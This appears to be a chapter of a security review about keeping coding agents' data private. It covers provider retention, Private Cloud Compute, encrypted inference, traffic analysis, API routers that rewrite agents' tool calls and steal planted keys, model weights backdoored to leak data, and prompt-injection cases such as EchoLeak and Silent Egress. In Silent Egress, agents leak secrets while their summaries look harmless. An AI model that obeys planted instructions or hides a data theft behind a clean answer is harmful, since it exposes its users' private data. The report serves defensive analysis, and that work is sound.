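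Reputation matters too. Gergely predicts that Grok Build will have to charge far less than its rivals before security teams approve it, and that regaining trust will take years. In July, xAI stopped the uploads, promised to delete the data and published its code within three days, which suggests that it saw the same danger. When the preservation order against OpenAI became public, Willison thought paying API customers might leave for providers that could offer firmer retention terms. He also saw OpenAI's resistance to the order as evidence against the common belief that it trains on everything it receives regardless of its promises.

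But concern for its reputation restrains a company only when outsiders can discover what it does. cereblab caught Grok Build because the extra data crossed a connection that the researcher controlled. If xAI had sent nothing extra but had quietly kept every request to the model for years, no test on the developer's machine could have distinguished it from a provider that deleted each request at once, because the traffic would have looked the same. The absence of similar scandals at other providers is therefore decent evidence about what their client software uploads, but much weaker evidence about what they store.

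Contracts have the same weakness. A customer can sue over a breach only after learning of it, and as Lampson observed, a leak usually leaves no sign. SpaceXSI marks every API reply to show whether zero retention is active. This helps catch a wrong setting, but the mark comes from the company whose conduct is in question.

An audit comes closer to verifying deletion because the auditor can inspect the company's systems. But auditors test samples of a company's controls against a standard and do not trace one customer's code through every backup and log. SpaceXSI shares the details of its certifications only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, which excludes the individual developers whose repositories Grok Build uploaded. Unless those developers run a local model or rely on attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about the software a server runs, they have to trust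 that SpaceXSI deletes their code.

How much this matters depends on the data. A company whose code would interest few outsiders loses little if a provider keeps it longer than promised, but a law firm may have a duty to keep a client's files from everyone, including a court in someone else's lawsuit. Developers can replace any passwords and keys the agent has read without waiting for proof that the provider deleted its copies.

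## Private Cloud Compute and other ways to hide prompts from the provider

A remote model has to process the text of a request, but the company that runs the model need not be able to read it. Apple built its AI features on this idea in 2024. Small models on an iPhone or Mac handle simple requests, and larger models on Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handle harder ones. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets the goal that nobody except the user can access the data, not even Apple's staff while a server is processing it.

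Apple points out that outsiders generally cannot check ordinary providers' promises to limit what they keep, and that providers often struggle to enforce those promises internally. For example, an administrator backing up a failing server might accidentally copy user data. PCC instead relies on confidential computing, which runs a program on hardware that shields the program's data from whoever operates the machine.

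### How PCC handles a request

Before anyone sends a request, Apple publishes the software for every version of PCC that serves customers and records a measurement of each version in a public log. A measurement is a short fingerprint of the software, and any change to the code produces a different one. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without outsiders noticing.

When a user makes a request, the device gets a short list of available servers from PCC. Each server provides a measurement of the software it is running, signed with a key protected by its hardware. The device sends data only to servers whose measurements match the public log.

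The device then encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can decrypt it. With an ordinary provider, the encryption often ends at a machine that distributes traffic among servers and could log everything. PCC's traffic machines don't have the keys, so they can read only a few details, such as which model the request needs. The request also passes through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address, and carries a single-use credential that proves the request is valid without identifying the user. An attacker who broke into one PCC server would therefore find it hard to steer a particular person's requests there.

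The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the user's data. Administrators cannot log in remotely, and the server has no general-purpose log, so only statistics that Apple specified in advance can leave it. If a bug left data on the disk, a restart would make it unreadable, because the server chooses a new disk encryption key each time it starts and never saves it.

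This is close to what Lampson wanted from a confined program, because it keeps nothing between calls and the hardware enforces the limits even against the program's owner.

### Who the user still has to trust

PCC users must still trust Apple a great deal. Apple designs PCC's original chips, signs the software, certifies the servers and writes the code on the phone that checks them. But PCC makes it harder for Apple to cheat unnoticed. To run software that copied requests, Apple would have to either put it in the public log, where researchers could examine it, or subvert the hardware or the phone's checks. Apple probably couldn't look at many requests without leaving evidence, though Green's "I can't" is too strong.

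That evidence could take a while to appear, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it and releases only part of the source code. Researchers therefore have to work out much of what the software does from its compiled form.

Attestation also proves only which software is running, and that software can have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw in PCC's setup software. A researcher found it with Apple's research tools and earned a $150,000 award. An ordinary provider's servers may have equally serious flaws that no outsider can find. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that sets up PCC servers.

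Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some of the Intel and AMD hardware that companies use for confidential computing. The chipmakers replied that the protections were not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Apple does plan for an attacker who can reach the machines. It takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing the server with a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Because each device encrypts its request for only a few servers, one compromised server could decrypt only a small share of the traffic.

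The weaknesses of other companies' hardware became more relevant to PCC in June 2026, when Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that these servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs (the chips that run the model) and a Google security chip. For any component that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software, so defeating one manufacturer's attestation should not be enough. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so early users had somewhat weaker guarantees.

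### Similar services and coding agents

Meta and Google announced similar services in 2025. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, and Google's Private AI Compute handles features on its Pixel phones. In both, the user's device checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request for that server. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published research on a similar design that year.

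Apple, Google and Meta built these services for their own consumer products, so a developer cannot simply configure a coding agent to use them. PCC's newer models use tools, but for Apple's own assistant. Claude Code and Codex normally send their requests to servers where the provider can read them.

One reason may be that model providers want to detect misuse, which is also why Anthropic made an exception to its zero-retention agreements. A sealed server would hide all users' requests from Anthropic's investigators, including those of criminals. Automatic filters could run inside the server, but staff would find it much harder to follow up on anything suspicious.

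Suitable hardware is becoming more available. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that in November 2026 Google paired its own AI chips with AMD processors to offer confidential AI computing. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil already run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on attested servers that other software can call. Developers who can change where their agent sends requests could use such a service, but they would have to give up the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

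### Computing on encrypted data

PCC has to decrypt a request before the model can use it. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the design exceptional. The review explains that Apple needed the unencrypted text because homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with data it cannot read, could not yet handle large language models.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Suppose a customer wants a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. The customer multiplies both by a secret number, 17, and sends 51 and 68. The server adds them and returns 119, which the customer divides by 17 to get 7. The server can also multiply them and return 3,468, which the customer divides by 17 twice to get 12.

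A real server would soon find the factor that 51 and 68 share, so practical schemes hide the numbers with random noise. An encrypted number can go through only so many multiplications before the server has to refresh it, which is slow. Language models also need operations such as division, which the server can only approximate with many additions and multiplications.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Themis, their open-source system, to run the whole of Llama-3-8B this way, a small model by current standards. The user's computer turns the prompt into numbers and encrypts them, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the user's computer decrypts the result. The server needed 366.4 seconds to process 128 tokens, about a third of a page, on one NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre GPU.

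Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for an input of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one GPU has to read the model's 16 GB of parameters from memory once, which takes about 5 milliseconds. If the whole unencrypted job takes 10 milliseconds, encryption makes it more than 9,000 times slower on one GPU.

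Those times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (2026) estimates that Llama-3-8B needs 1.61 minutes to write each token of an encrypted reply. In *ROSETTA* (2026), Yu, Ding and colleagues rebuilt Cachemir's method and estimated about eight minutes per token on the same type of GPU. Their own method was 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than their version of Cachemir. Both teams estimated the total by timing parts of the calculation separately, rather than timing a complete run.

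Some systems also need the user's computer to take part after every token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process on the server. Their improvements cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544, but the model was the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Even the best Llama figure is far too slow for a coding agent. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues logged, the median reply was 214 tokens and the median session had 25 tool calls. At 1.61 minutes per token, one reply would take nearly six hours, and 25 replies would take six days. These estimates leave out the time to read the code, and the model would be much weaker than those developers use now.

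Other cryptographic methods split the work among several parties so that none of them sees the complete input. Fan and colleagues note that the parties must exchange large amounts of data and that these methods usually depend on the parties not colluding. Homomorphic encryption avoids both problems and is improving quickly, but for now it suits short, very sensitive questions to small models.

### Removing secrets before sending

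A cheaper approach is redaction, in which software on the developer's machine replaces sensitive text with placeholders before sending a request and restores the originals in the reply. The software has to recognise a secret to remove it, so redaction works well for text with a distinctive format, such as a credit card number or a common type of access key, but less well for an ordinary-looking password or a diagnosis described in a sentence.

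Source code is harder to redact because the code itself is often the secret. A trading firm might want to hide its pricing formula, but a model cannot fix an error in the formula if the formula is left out of the prompt. Renaming functions and variables hides some of the meaning, but the model uses those names to interpret the program, and the remaining structure may still reveal the method.

Redaction can also hide the bug that the agent is supposed to fix. Suppose a test fails because a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. If the redaction software replaces the name with "CUSTOMER_1", the prompt no longer contains the apostrophe that caused the failure. The software also has to use the same replacements across source files, error messages and test output, and reverse them exactly when the agent edits a file, because one mistake could break a working program.

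Redaction is therefore most useful as a backup, for passwords that the agent should not have been able to read in the first place.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

None of these methods hides the size and timing of messages. Many AI services stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, and longer tokens make slightly larger messages. Encryption hides the words but barely changes these sizes, so an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can record a reply's pattern without being able to read it. Inferring information from such patterns is called traffic analysis. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' replies and infer the topics of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

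Microsoft (2025) announced that the pattern of encrypted traffic can also reveal the topic of a user's question, even when a provider sends tokens in groups. In *Whisper Leak*, its researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models from major providers. They trained software to tell 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal from 11,716 unrelated ones, using only the encrypted traffic. The software scored above 97% for 17 of the models, on a scale where random guessing would score about 50%.

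The researchers also estimated how well the software would work if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For the same 17 models, they projected that it could catch a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms. For eight of those models, it could catch half.

The data are too limited to support these projections. To catch a fifth of such rare conversations with even half of its alarms correct, the software could raise at most one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated conversations. A collection of 11,716 unrelated questions is too small to show a rate that low. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution, but they also found that more training data made the attack stronger, and they did not test longer conversations, which might reveal more.

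OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of extra text to each piece of a streamed reply to disguise token lengths, and Mistral does something similar. Some other providers declined to act, and several never responded.

On one model that Microsoft hosts, the extra text reduced the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft still considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit, which is plausible because a small drop in score matters a lot when the target is rare. For example, on an unprotected model where the attack scored 93.4%, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the money-laundering conversations would have had more than 40 false alarms for each correct one.

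In a simulation, sending tokens in larger groups worked well for most of the models, although replies then appear less smoothly. Adding dummy messages helped somewhat but doubled or tripled the traffic. Microsoft advises worried users to turn off streaming or use a VPN, which hides the service they are contacting from the local network.

Agents may be easier to recognise than chats because the number of requests they make and the pauses between those requests vary with the task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work on ten kinds of task, including coding and contract analysis. They identified the kind of task from encrypted traffic with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still recognise tasks from only one agent's traffic. They ran the models on their own machines, so the study does not test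 the providers' fixes. They also assumed that the eavesdropper already had examples of every kind of task, which makes identification easier than it would be in practice.

This poses little risk to a company fixing routine bugs, because the pattern does not reveal its source code to an eavesdropper. The risk is greater for a journalist or dissident, who may be in danger if an eavesdropper learns even the topic.

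### Running the model locally

A model on the developer's own machine is the only option here that sends nothing to a model provider. It also makes a strict sandbox practical, because the agent can work with the network switched off, while a remote model requires at least one open connection. The developer still has to switch the network off, because client software can upload files the model never requested, as Grok Build did, and any web search sends data to the search engine.

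The models available for local use are somewhat behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the most capable open-weight models were four months behind on average.

Benchmarks with public questions may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests may better indicate how models perform on unfamiliar work.

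Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most individuals. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so a company would need at least 18 H100s, spread across several servers, just to hold them. An RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of perhaps 50 billion parameters, so a developer with only one of these cards has to accept a much weaker model.

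A company can buy the servers and share them among its developers, which makes sense if it has many developers or very sensitive code. Renting them is easier but again involves an outside operator, so the company would need confidential computing or a contract it trusts.

### The commands that come back

Hiding the prompt does not make the returned commands safe. An attested server can run exactly the software its owner published while the model follows instructions planted in a library's documentation. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, so their encryption keeps the prompt private but does not guarantee an honest reply. A local model can also follow planted instructions, and a downloaded model may contain a hidden backdoor. Encrypting traffic all the way to an attested server stops a router from altering the reply, but the model can still produce a harmful command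 itself. If the model tells the agent to send a private file to a stranger and the developer's machine runs the command, the stranger gets the file even though the provider never saw it.

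## API routers that changed the commands sent to agents

A coding agent carries out the tool calls in the replies it receives, so whoever controls a reply controls the agent's next action. The agent software checks a tool call's format but cannot check who wrote it, because the reply contains no proof of what the model produced. This matters little on a direct connection, where TLS shows that the reply came from the provider's server, but much more when the agent reaches the provider through a router.

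### Where the encryption ends

People use routers because one account can give access to models from many companies, and the router can switch to another model when one fails. Resellers may also charge less or serve countries that the model provider does not. OpenRouter is a well-known commercial router, and companies can run their own with free software such as LiteLLM.

To use a router, the developer enters its address where the provider's address would normally go. The agent then opens an encrypted connection to the router, which decrypts the request, chooses a provider and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The reply returns the same way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that routers are designed to work like this, so a dishonest operator can read and change the whole conversation without breaking any encryption.

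Routers can also form chains. A developer might buy access from a reseller, who buys it from a larger reseller, who uses OpenRouter, which forwards the requests to the company running the model. The developer knows only the first reseller, but all four parties can read and alter everything.

### What 428 routers did

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routers abuse this position. The researchers bought access to 28 routers from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

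*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full study, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it inside a sandbox, on tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and handling files. They carried out every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent then reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had replaced a command or package with one an attacker controlled.

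Nine routers changed the commands sent to agents, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones did so only under certain conditions, so a short test would have missed the changes. Nine is a minimum, because other routers may have changed commands only under conditions that the researchers never met.

A router can also steal secrets without changing anything, and the customer sees no difference. To detect this, the researchers sent planted credentials through the routers and checked whether anyone used them. Seventeen of the free routers handled a planted key for Amazon's cloud service that someone later used. In one case, someone also emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet, which held less than $50.

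### How common the problem is

About 2% of the routers injected malicious code, but the sample covered only part of the market. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that anonymous resellers and free public routers are the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers were built from two free software templates. Liu and colleagues did not test OpenRouter, LiteLLM or the private gateways that large companies run.

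The paid sample is also too small to show that paid routers are safer than free ones. Even if the researchers had chosen the 28 routers at random, finding one bad one would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 18%. None of the 28 misused a credential, but if paid routers did so at the same rate as free ones, a sample of that size would contain no cases about 30% of the time.

The credential results also do not prove that the operator the researchers dealt with stole the key. Any router in a chain could have stolen it, or an intruder could have taken it from one of them. This makes little difference to a customer whose key has been stolen.

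A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 routers from more respectable services, which had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal. The researchers screened 3,332 replies to ordinary requests about code and software installation and could not confirm any malicious additions.

That result is reassuring about the routers' everyday behaviour, but it does not contradict the earlier one. If 2% of routers were malicious, a sample of 20 would include no malicious routers about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent separate, harmless requests rather than running an agent with real tools and credentials, so they might not have triggered an attack aimed at agents. For this reason, they warn against combining the two studies' rates.

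The researchers did find other discrepancies. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, but this did not happen again when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether those routers had added hidden text or counted tokens differently, and they did not accuse anyone of malice. Hidden text would matter because a router that adds instructions to a request can influence the model's commands without changing the reply.

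### A leaked key and a set of decoys

A router can also expose its customers even if its operator means no harm. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups where router operators gather. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and traffic from more than seven Codex sessions passed through the account. Resellers can offer cheap access by using leaked keys, and the account's owner may be able to read requests from the resellers' customers.

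In a second experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured routers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people soon built them into working router chains. The decoys carried about 2 billion tokens. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and the researchers could see 99 credentials in it. They kept only summary data and scrambled fingerprints of the traffic.

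Of those 440 sessions, 401 (91%) were running without human approval of each command. In those sessions, the owner of a decoy could have altered a reply, and the developer's machine would have run the command in it before anyone saw it. These developers were using cheap or free access through unknown intermediaries, and other Codex users may be more careful. The developers had no way to discover the decoys because each had configured only the first router in the chain.

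### How LiteLLM came to carry malware

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM itself containing malicious code to PyPI, the public index of Python packages from which programmers usually install it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code searched for passwords, cloud keys and login keys and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company.

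LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its software before release. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. According to an official Python advisory reposted by Openwall (2026), this exposed one of LiteLLM's access tokens, and the false versions appeared afterwards. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead repeats Liu and colleagues' explanation, "dependency confusion", in which an attacker tricks an installer into fetching a public package instead of a private one with the same name. LiteLLM's own account does not support that explanation. LiteLLM says an attacker bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly.

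The malware was discovered largely by chance. According to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, a mistake in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch about 70 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but Integrity360 and NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* say PyPI blocked them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and that is the safer window to use.

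The malware did not reach people who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image, because the company had fixed the exact version of every component in it. People who had requested the latest version of LiteLLM, or used another program that requested it, could receive the malware automatically. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate, and rebuilt its release process. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that a check of the previous 20 versions, which an outside firm reviewed, found no sign of tampering.

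The published accounts describe stolen credentials and a backdoor but no altered commands. But one of the infected files was part of the router program itself, so the attackers' code could have read and changed every conversation that passed through it. A company that avoids anonymous resellers by running its own router still depends on that router's software and on the tools used to build it. Ordinary flaws can expose the company too. In August, LiteLLM fixed one that let any logged-in user make the router send the company's provider keys to a destination the user chose.

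### What coding agents did with altered replies

Liu and colleagues built a test router and sent altered tool calls through it to four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. None checked whether the calls matched what the model had written. They measured only whether the calls arrived in a usable form. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents went on to run altered calls.

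Their test system, SIDEL, records an ordinary session and then replays it with one altered reply, so any change in the agent's actions must come from the alteration. The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, writing faulty code, stealing private data and tampering with the packages a project depends on. They inserted each call into three bug-fixing tasks, which gave 1,200 trials for each combination of agent and settings. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

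The agents blocked no altered calls in any of the ten permission settings tested. Some of the restrictions were only instructions to the model, and the automatic reviewers relied on a model reached through the same router that altered the calls. The researchers also tested Claude Code with four models, two from DeepSeek and one each from Kimi and Qwen. The choice of model did not affect the number of calls blocked, as expected when the router changes the reply after the model has finished it.

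The agents mostly still fixed the bugs. The success rate fell by about one percentage point with the DeepSeek models and seven with the other two, so a developer who checked only the result would rarely notice anything.

Fu and colleagues' 0% figure excludes the Claude Code setting in which a person approves each action. They counted a defence as failing once the agent started a harmful action, even if a sandbox then limited the damage. They ran each combination of task and harmful call only once per configuration, and their 400 calls are not a sample of real attacks. The agents' automatic checks did not protect them from a dishonest router in these tests, but the study did not measure how much harm would follow on a well-confined machine.

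However, a sandbox would not help against every alteration. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, used a router to plant weaknesses in code that a model had written for short programming problems. The altered solutions passed their tests 62.4% of the time, against 65.4% for unaltered ones, and 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed contained the planted weakness. A sandbox would not block this code, because writing code is the agent's job, and the damage appears later, when someone runs the finished program.

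### Checks on the developer's machine

Both groups tested defences that a developer can install without help from the provider. One group tested a policy gate, which blocks commands that download from addresses outside an allowlist or install unlisted packages, and anomaly screening, which scores each tool call by how unusual it looks. Fu and colleagues tested a similar allowlist and also had a second model review each call over a direct connection that bypassed the router.

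| Defence | Tested by | Harmful calls caught | Effect on harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Liu and colleagues | 100% | Blocked 1.0% of them |
| Anomaly screening | Liu and colleagues | 89% of simple alterations, about half of the subtler ones | Flagged 6.7% of them |
| Allowlist | Fu and colleagues | 31% to 44% | Made up 30% to 44% of all blocked calls |
| Review by a second model | Fu and colleagues | 39% to 64% | Made up 9% to 53% of all blocked calls |

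The policy gate and the allowlist work in much the same way, and their results differ largely because the tests did. Liu and colleagues tested the gate on downloads and package installations, which it is built to stop. Many of the calls that Fu and colleagues wrote involved neither, such as a change that introduces a bug, and an allowlist of addresses and packages does not cover those. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew how the gate worked could get past it every time. They still rate it the strongest defence that developers can use today, and it is worth having against careless attackers.

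Anomaly screening is less practical. The median session that Zhu and colleagues logged had 25 tool calls, so at a false alarm rate of 6.7%, a developer would see one or two false alarms in such a session and might start ignoring them. When the researchers tuned the screening to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of the simple alterations and almost none of the package substitutions.

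When other models reviewed the agents' calls, the best reviewer caught 64% of the crudest alterations, but none caught more than 52% of the subtler kinds. In some tests, more than half of the calls that one reviewer blocked were harmless.

Liu and colleagues also tested a transparency log, which keeps a local record of every request and reply, along with the router's address. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident the company can use it to find out which sessions used the router and which keys it needs to replace. The log has to be stored where the router's operator cannot reach it, and it needs protection because it may contain secrets.

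All these defences can only check a tool call's content, because the developer's machine never receives the original call to compare it with.

### Replies signed by the provider

Liu et al. and Luo et al. both propose that providers sign their tool calls. A digital signature is a short code that the provider computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and any change to the message makes the check fail. Email already uses a similar system, DKIM, to show that a message came from the domain it claims.

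Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c. A program next to the model signs the tool calls, and a small program on the developer's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. Two details make this harder than it sounds:

- Honest routers often rearrange a reply's formatting, which would break a signature on the exact text. The program therefore signs a standard form that contains only the tool calls, their order and settings, and the reason the model stopped.
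- A dishonest router could simply remove the signature. The developer's computer therefore has to know in advance that this provider signs its replies, and it must get the public key through a channel that the router does not control.

The signature also covers the session, the turn and a fingerprint of the request, so a router cannot reuse an old signed command to answer a new request. The developer's computer signs outgoing requests as well, which would expose a router that added hidden text. In tests on a popular router program, sign-c rejected every altered reply, accepted every unaltered one, and added 0.0167% to the response time. A router could still block messages, but the developer would notice.

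Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls, although signing seems easy and effective. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of possible rules for AI in use, describes some partial steps. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning text so that its own servers can recognise it when a customer sends it back. OpenAI can enforce the format of a tool call, but this does not verify where the call came from. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps logs but does not sign individual calls. Providers may see little reason to do more, since TLS already protects customers who connect directly, and some resellers exist to serve people the provider has chosen not to serve.

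Signing would not have protected the planted cloud keys, because the router reads secrets in the request before it reaches the provider. Encrypting the request for the provider would stop that, and sign-c offers this as an option that leaves only the routing details readable. Xie and colleagues propose a design called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. The part of the router that handles readable text runs inside protected hardware, and the developer's computer checks an attestation before it sends anything, much as an iPhone does with Private Cloud Compute. That part is only 851 lines long and added about six milliseconds per request. In their tests, AEGIS blocked every kind of attack that Liu and colleagues had described. The router's operator has to install it, though, and one who makes money from stolen keys will not. But honest operators could use it to distinguish themselves,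 and customers could refuse to use routers without it.

For a developer who can reach the provider directly, removing the router is simpler than any of this.

### Trust in the provider and the weights

A valid signature proves where a command came from, but not that the command is safe. The provider's server would also sign a harmful command if text planted in a file the agent had read led the model to write it, or if an intruder had taken control of the server. AEGIS has the same limit, as does any attested server.

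Xie and colleagues and Fu and colleagues assume an honest provider, so their results are not evidence that providers are honest. There is still some reason to trust providers not to send harmful commands, because such commands, unlike secretly kept requests, leave evidence on a machine the customer controls, where a log can preserve it. A provider with many thousands of customers would probably be caught if it did this often, but an attack on one chosen customer would be much harder to discover.

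The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are the remaining source of commands. Zhang and Pei's *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describe how researchers have built data theft into the weights, so that the model leaks data through its tools without any malicious prompt for a filter to find. A developer who runs a downloaded model locally no longer has to trust a router or a provider's server for the commands, but does have to trust everyone who trained or modified the model. A signature on the downloaded file can show that it is the one the publisher released, but not what the publisher trained the model to do.

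## EchoLeak and the use of planted text to make agents send data out

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The flaw let an outsider steal a company's private data by e-mailing one employee. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the attack as "zero-click" because it worked without the employee clicking on anything.

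Copilot can read e-mail, stored files, chats and internal documents, among other sources, to answer questions about a person's work, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. In the attack described in Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711*, an outsider sent an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions for Copilot. The instructions had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a routine question and its search added the e-mail to the model's input. The model then followed the instructions and gathered private data, and its answer triggered a request that carried the data to the outsider's server.

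Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, and nobody stole a password, so ordinary access rules had nothing to block. TechRepublic reports that the researchers complained that an "underprivileged email" should have no connection with privileged data.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Only Microsoft could search its records for such evidence. According to the public register GCVE, only Microsoft hosts Copilot, so it could repair the flaw centrally and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory described the flaw as "AI command injection" that let an attacker disclose information over a network. A later advisory, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information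 Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), announced another flaw through which Copilot could reveal data.

### Three conditions for a theft

A few days after the disclosure, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) used EchoLeak to illustrate the danger of combining private data, untrusted content and a means of outside communication. Copilot had all three, since it could read the employee's files, anyone could add text to its input by sending an e-mail, and its answers could trigger requests to other servers.

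Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. An agent without access to private data has nothing to leak, and one that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions. An agent that cannot send data out may still follow those instructions, but the data will not reach the attacker.

Willison lists 17 such cases since April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This makes commercial sense because an office assistant needs to read e-mail and files to be useful, but few customers need it to contact unknown servers by obscure means. But the model is still as easy to mislead as before, so an attacker who finds another open route can get data out again.

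Willison points out that an agent can send data out through any tool that makes a web request, by loading an image, or by showing the user a link to click. Users can also add routes themselves. Many agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to plug in tools from different suppliers, so a user may combine a tool that reads private files with another that fetches web pages. Neither supplier can then make the combination safe. GitHub's own MCP tool met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish proposed changes.

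### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of the text as code. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

Language models have no such fix, because instructions and data reach them together. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction in a document. If it is repairing a failing test, for example, it may need to follow the set-up steps in the project's README, which someone other than the user wrote. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

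The model's judgement can also vary between runs on the same text. If a developer tells the model to disregard planted instructions and it does so in a dozen trials, the developer still learns little about how it would respond to the next phrasing an attacker might choose.

### Watching the network instead of the answer

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), a study by researchers at eBay, measured what data left the machine, whereas many safety tests examine what a model writes to the user. The researchers planted instructions in a web page and asked an agent to summarise it. The agent software automatically collected the page's title, description and other text and passed them to the model, along with an invented secret. The researchers also ran a server that recorded any data sent to it.

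The attacks varied in where on the page the instructions appeared, whether the agent reached the page directly, and whether the secret was to be sent in one piece or several. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times. The agent sent data to the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those 423 runs, the summary shown to the user looked harmless. In 120 runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the server.

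The 88% is weak evidence about commercial agents, because Lan and colleagues tested one small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, gave it hardly any standing instructions and put the secret directly in its input. They describe the set-up as favourable to the attacker. The 95% matters more because it affects how agents should be tested. An agent can write a good summary and leak the secret in the same run, so a tester who reads only the summary will miss most of the thefts, as will a user who judges the agent by its answers.

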